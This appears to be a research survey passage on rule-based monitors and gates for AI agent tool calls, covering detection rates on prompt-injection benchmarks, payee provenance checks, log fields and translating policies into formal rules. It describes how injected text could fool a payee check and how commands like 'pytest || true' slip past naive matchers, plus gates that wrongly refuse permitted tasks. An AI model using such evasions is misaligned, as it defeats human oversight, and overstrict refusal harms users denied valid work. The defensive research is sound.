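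The results also depend on how the program sorted the calls. An early version searched for the letters "ack" to find acknowledgements, but this also matched "slack" in the names of two tools. The program therefore counted 595 ordinary calls as approvals, which stopped the rules from raising alarms for the rest of those runs. It also mistook some lookups for payments or approvals. Correcting these mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues then compared the program's choices with their own labels for 54 tools, and 47 matched. Under other reasonable classifications, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

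Some harm can't be detected from the types or order of calls. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm depends on the meaning of a text, such as a harmful message. The same is true of most unsafe records in R-Judge, which explains the low detection rate there. But more specific rules can catch some R-Judge cases. In one record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. The general rules don't cover this action, but a rule requiring consent for permanent access flags it.

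### Why the approvals are missing

An approval is a response to a proposed action, so someone must have a chance to respond. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, and none of the 68 tools requests an approval. The logs therefore cannot contain approvals for any method to find.

Kekatos and colleagues compared the attack collections with 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing data.

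| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the harmful call or the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The STAC figure is low despite the longer conversations. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 chains, and a strict search of user messages found them in 39. Only 3 chains had an approval before the harmful call, where it could have justified the call.

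In all 1,039 τ-bench runs counted in the last column, the user grants permission in reply to a message from the agent. These runs make up between 46.5% and 65.4% of the runs for each combination of domain and model. None of the 26 tools records approvals, so a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss all of these confirmations. To detect them, the monitor would have to interpret the conversation, or the agent would need a tool that records them, as in Agent-C.

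The missing approvals are therefore a fault of the attack collections, not of agent records in general. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the same five rules would catch when approvals are available. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### Checking where a payee came from

AgentDojo's records do contain some useful history. Consider two banking runs in which an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier, and the lookup returns the supplier's account number from an earlier payment. The agent pays that account. In the second run, an email asks the agent to pay an account that appears nowhere except in the email. The two runs have the same sequence of tools, but a monitor can tell them apart by the provenance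 of the account number:

∀p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

Here *known_payee(p)* holds when p appears in a sender or recipient field in the earlier record. The table shows how this check and further information in the record would change the results on the banking tasks. It covers only the payment rule, so the benign rate in the first row is lower than the rate for all five rules together.

| What the monitor can use | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flagged attacks that untrusted text could hide |
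|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | – |
| Also the payee and earlier payees | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also which lookup returned the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | not testable | not testable | not testable |
| Also times and system state | not testable | not testable | not testable |

For GPT-4o, the benign alarm rate fell by 20 percentage points, but that is only five runs (from 11 of 25 to 6). The median reduction across the 22 models was 8 points, so GPT-4o is a favourable case. A similar rule for email, which flags recipients who aren't in the agent's directory, lowered the benign alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Including both provenance checks in the set of five rules lowered the benign alarm rate across all four types of task from 29.0% to 24.2% and hardly changed detection.

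These rates are still too high for a gate that refuses calls automatically. If one banking run in 100 contained a successful attack, the monitor with the payee check would flag, on average, 0.70 attacks and 23.8 benign runs per 100 runs, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

The simple provenance check also has a serious weakness, because it trusts text that looks like a directory or account entry even though an attacker may have influenced it. In an offline test, untrusted text could make the attacker's account or address appear familiar in 94% of the flagged banking attacks and 99% of the flagged email attacks, and the monitor would then have raised no alarm under this rule.

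The improved check trusts a value only if it was returned by a lookup that the agent issued. This removed the weakness in every tested case without changing the detection or benign rates. The check still relies on the tool that answers the lookup, so it doesn't protect against a compromised tool. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, for example that a trusted contact must have existed before the session began and that an approval must name the exact payee and amount. They couldn't test these because the records lack the necessary fields.

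On the original records, the simple and improved checks flag the same runs. A benchmark without attacks on the monitor would therefore give them the same score, even though the simple check is much easier to defeat.

### What a record should contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in an agent's record. The examples in the table apply them to payments and releases.

| Fields | What a monitor could check with them |
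|---|---|
| timestamp | An approval is less than 24 hours old |
| actor, tool, action | A human and not the agent approved the release |
| object, recipient | The approval covers this patch or this payee |
| source, trust domain | The account number comes from the company's own records |
| approval identifier, session identifier | Two payments don't use the same approval |
| state before, state after | No release freeze was in force, and the deployment took effect |

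The three attack collections record tools and actions, and in some runs the object or recipient. None has real timestamps or a structured record of the system's state. Software that runs an agent has all this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it should take little extra work.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs themselves to show what timestamps would make possible. MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after consent. It also classified 1,400 generated traces correctly. Because the researchers generated those traces from the same rules that MonPoly checked, the result is evidence that the monitor works as intended, but not that the rules would detect real attacks.

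Adding a field doesn't make its contents trustworthy. An approval identifier is weak evidence of approval if the agent can fill it in, so the software that receives the human's decision should write it. The twelve fields include a timestamp but don't show which messages had reached an agent when it acted, so a record of several agents would also need causal information, such as vector clocks.

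## Who writes the rules, and how are real calls matched to them?

Even with a complete record, every check depends on two translations. Someone turns a written policy or a tool description into a formal rule, and a program turns each raw call into an event named in the rule. Proofs take the results of both steps as given, so they can't reveal a mistake in either.

### One policy, three rules

Suppose a company's policy is "refunds need approval". Does a human have to approve each refund, each customer or each session? Let refund(r, c, s) mean that the agent pays refund r to customer c in session s, and let approve(r, c, s) mean that a human approves that refund in that session. An underscore stands for any value. The three readings, each for all r, c and s, are:

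- *Per refund:* refund(r, c, s) → once approve(r, _, _)
- *Per customer:* refund(r, c, s) → once approve(_, c, _)
- *Per session:* refund(r, c, s) → once approve(_, _, s)

In the following trace, a human approves refunds 1 and 4 for Ana during session 1. The agent then pays four refunds.

| Refund | Customer | Session | Per refund | Per customer | Per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1 | holds | holds | holds |
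| 2 | Ana | 1 | **broken** | holds | holds |
| 3 | Ben | 1 | **broken** | **broken** | holds |
| 4 | Ana | 2 | holds | holds | **broken** |

Each of these rules is consistent, so a solver can't choose between them. The person responsible for the policy can decide by judging refund 2 and, if necessary, refund 3. If refund 2 is wrong, each refund needs its own approval. If refund 2 is acceptable, their judgment of refund 3 decides between the other two rules.

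Such ambiguity can change research results. *NOMOS*, a compiler that turns written policies into rules for a gate, uses τ²-bench's policies, which require the customer's confirmation before a change. With no gate, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls on airline tasks broke a rule if each change needed its own confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covered every change the agent had announced. On retail tasks, the gate raised the share of runs that succeeded without a violation to 47.8%, from 41.0% under the stricter reading and 47.1% under the looser one.

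Ordering words cause similar problems. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, distinguishes "if A occurs, it must come after B" from "A and B must both occur, in that order". When a human rejects a release and the agent correctly doesn't deploy it, the run satisfies "if the agent deploys, an approval must come first" but fails the rule requiring both events.

### Rules written by experts

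People who know the policy can write the rules by hand. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used four hand-written gates on τ²-bench's airline tasks. *NOMOS* reports that these gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Many projects now have a language model write the first draft of the rules. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a model draft them, then checked each policy clause by clause to make sure every enforceable rule about state changes had a formula. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. Soteria's count of zero violations doesn't cover any clause that these formulas omit.

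Rules written by experts can also be wrong. *NOMOS* uses a second, hand-written set of rules to measure violations independently of its compiled rules. The researchers audited 160 calls by comparing this set's verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the conversations. The two disagreed on 77 calls. The transcripts showed that Claude was wrong on 30 of these and that the hand-written rules had missed three violations. One case remained unresolved, and the other 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation requirement. After the researchers added two rules to cover the missed violations, the measured violation rate on retail tasks with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

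### Rules translated by a language model

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that splits translation into three steps. *Lifting* replaces the phrases for events with placeholders, giving a sentence such as "prop_1 must hold until prop_2". *Translation* turns that sentence into logic. *Grounding* matches each placeholder to an event in the system. For example, the placeholder for "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should map to search(wine_glass). The table shows the best results for each scenario.

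| Scenario | Translation with placeholders | All phrases grounded correctly | All steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 100.0% | 68.6% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 100.0% | 51.4% | 60.1% |
| Warehouse | 100.0% | 13.0% | 46.2% |

The logic was therefore much easier to get right than the match to concrete events. Even the last column may be too favourable, because in two scenarios it is higher than the share of fully correct groundings. It also almost equals the share of rules that gave the right verdict on one good and one bad sample trace, a test that a wrong rule can pass. The language models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, are old, and the sentences come from only 43 templates, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform on real policies.

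*AgentSpec* (2025), whose rule language checks each call separately, tested rules written by OpenAI's o1. The model received a description of the agent and its tools, three example rules and, for two of the three types of agent, a tenth of the risky scenarios. On the remaining scenarios, its rules stopped 87.26% of risky code. For simulated household robots, the paper reports a precision (the share of blocked actions that were unsafe) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of unsafe actions that were blocked) of 70.96%. However, it also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall, so it's unclear how many unsafe actions got through. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

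Some rules were too broad and others too narrow. One rule, meant to stop robots from damaging things with liquids, banned all pouring, including watering plants. Rules about sensitive files sometimes covered only the files named in the examples.

In *NOMOS*, developers prepare a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and write a program to evaluate each one. The language model only selects conditions and assigns them to tools. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the assignments that appear in a majority of attempts. The table compares three sets of rules on the 50 airline tasks, each with the same agent and gate.

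| Who wrote the rules | Rules enforced | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, run locally | 10 | 47.6% |
| Experts | 16 | 42.8% |
| A frontier model | 14 | 46.4% |

The difference between Gemma's rules and the experts' was statistically significant for single attempts, but with only 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in other comparisons. A higher completion rate also doesn't show that a translation is more faithful, because agents may complete more tasks when a missing clause lets more calls through.

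Some systems also generate proofs when they translate a policy into code. In *interwhen* (2026), a model derives a specification from the policy, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. If the model misreads "refunds need approval" as requiring one approval per customer, the proof can still be valid even though the program enforces the wrong rule.

### Rules learned from traces

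A program can also derive rules from runs that people consider correct. The AgentLTL benchmark of Elkoussy and Perez derives its rules from a single reference run per task, so its sequence rule rejects harmless reordering. With more runs, a simple learner could keep the rule "a before b" if a came first in every run, and express it as a DECLARE constraint.

This still treats habits as requirements. Suppose a release agent runs the test before the scan in 90% of its releases. The probability that it does so in all 20 observed releases is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and in that case the learner would require test ≺ scan. If the agent always runs the test first, observing more releases won't correct the mistake.

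Bad runs cause the opposite error, since a single unapproved deployment among the examples removes the rule approve ≺ deploy. The learner could tolerate exceptions and keep any order found in 95% of runs, but it would then mistake more habits for rules. It also can't learn a rule about approvals if nobody recorded them. It is therefore better to ask the person responsible for the policy whether the learned rules are right than to have a gate enforce them.

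A program can also infer dependencies from tool descriptions. If one tool returns a customer identifier and another requires one, the program can propose that the first call must come before the second. But τ²-bench's retail domain has two tools that find a customer's identifier, one by email address and one by name and postcode. The rule should accept either tool, because requiring both would block valid runs. This method also misses approvals unless the deployment tool takes an approval identifier as an argument. *NOMOS* instead uses a table that its developers write by hand, listing which tools can satisfy each condition.

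### One call can hide several actions

The second translation gives each raw call the name of an event in the rules. This is difficult if the agent has a command line, because that one tool can do almost anything. For example, the agent might use it to run the tests with `pytest` and to deploy the release with `./deploy.sh`.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `pytest && ./deploy.sh` | Deploys only if the tests pass |
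| `pytest; ./deploy.sh` | Deploys even if the tests fail |
| `pytest \|\| true` | Reports success even if the tests fail |
| `cat deploy.sh` | Displays the script without running it |
| `make check` | Runs whatever the project's build file lists under "check" |

A matcher that searches for the word "deploy" blocks the harmless fourth command and may allow the fifth. If the agent has edited the build file, `make check` could deploy the release. Suppose it does, and the gate treats the command as *test*. In the release net, the mark moves from *untested* to *tested*, and *approved* stays empty. The release is then live without an approval, even though the proof that the net never deploys without one is still correct.

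A gate can avoid this by checking every event that a call *may* cause, but counting only those it *certainly* caused towards later preconditions. Before running `make check`, it should therefore assume that the command may deploy, and afterwards it should not record a passed test without further evidence. This caution blocks many harmless commands. Developers can reduce the number by removing the deployment credentials from the command line and providing a separate deployment tool.

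Tools with narrow names can have the same problem. τ²-bench's airline policy forbids changing the flights of a basic economy booking but allows a change of cabin. The tool `update_reservation_flights` makes both changes. The compiled rule in *NOMOS* blocks every use of this tool on such bookings, so it also refuses permitted cabin changes. *NOMOS* reports four confirmed false refusals. The hand-written rules have the same fault, so the two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have refused. A correct matcher would have to compare the flights in the call with those in the booking and report a flight change only if they differ.

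General-purpose classification by tool name is no safer. The program used by Kekatos and colleagues agreed with their labels for only 87% of tools, and a wrong match can lead to a test database being confused with the production one.

Free text is even harder to match to rules, because the same message tool might send a receipt, a promise of a refund or a customer's private data. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for sequences of calls, uses a language model as a classifier for conditions that depend on meaning, and fixed rules to check order and data values. Any mistake the classifier makes produces an incorrect event.

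*NOMOS* uses a crude test instead of a classifier in its banking rules. The test counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or has paid them before. In 8 of 288 attack runs on AgentDojo, the agent made a payment that an attacker had asked for but sent it to a known payee, usually instead of the attacker. The gate allowed these payments even though the user hadn't requested them.

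### Finding mistakes in the rules

Programs can find some bad rules without interpreting the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a model write rules in Cedar. A deterministic check then looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the declared tools, and rules that contradict each other. Another check compares the rules with the policy's meaning, and the model revises them until they pass.

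In the airline domain, *NOMOS* found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules:

- 11 applied to all tools when they should have covered specific ones
- 8 depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have
- 5 required a condition that no tool in the domain can satisfy
- 5 required the customer's confirmation for lookups

In the retail domain, 7 of 53 candidates had defects. Four of them turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that identify the user, so no conversation could have continued. In a separate test with all checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including a login requirement for all 14 tools in the airline domain, which has no login tool.

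These checks examine each rule separately, so they can miss rules that block each other, as separately computed supervisors can. A developer can find many such deadlocks as follows:

1. List the calls that are possible at the start.
2. Add the conditions that these calls can make true.
3. Add any calls whose preconditions are now met, and return to the second step until nothing changes.

Any call that never appears on the list is permanently blocked. A call on the list may also be permanently blocked, because another call can use up or cancel a condition it needs. Finding these deadlocks requires searching the reachable markings of a Petri net.

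A rule can also be enforced exactly as written and still be wrong, so developers can test rules on recorded runs. In a telecom domain, *NOMOS* turned "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that the agent had passed without a gate. *NOMOS* looks for rules that refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in such runs. This check finds rules that are too strict, but a rule that blocks nothing also passes it. Developers therefore also need traces known to be bad, preferably ones that differ from a good trace in a single event, such as a missing approval before a release.

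*Back-translation* checks the meaning more directly. Palumbo and colleagues have a language model describe each formal rule without seeing the original policy, then compare the description with the policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar comparison to select rules for a person to review. This method depends on accurate descriptions. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough. Their tool computes which requests a policy allows and rejects summaries that don't match closely enough. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

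### Strict rules and loose rules

When a policy's meaning remains unclear, developers have to decide which kind of mistake they prefer, and the form of a rule can determine which kind occurs. As in the code-review example, when records are missing, a rule that requires a favourable record is safer than one that looks for an unfavourable record. *NOMOS* therefore requires a favourable record for confirmations and authorisations.

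Strict rules can prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, one compiled rule never applied because it checked an argument called "recipient", which the tool didn't have. The compiler replaced it with a broader rule that prohibited any target the user hadn't named. Attacks that led to a harmful call fell from 15 of 105 runs to none, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks in this domain require the agent to find the target by reading messages.

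Developers can estimate when a stricter rule is worthwhile. Let v be the share of calls that violate the policy, m the share of those violations that only the stricter rule catches, and b the share of valid calls that only the stricter rule blocks. If a violation costs H and a wrong refusal costs C, the stricter rule is better if

v × m × H > (1 − v) × b × C

With v = 1%, m = 50% and b = 20%, a violation must cost about 40 times as much as a wrong refusal. An unapproved refund of $500 may well meet this condition if a refusal only means that a manager must answer one more question. If the refusal leaves the customer unable to get a valid refund, C is much higher, and the company may do better to loosen the rule and audit the refunds afterwards.
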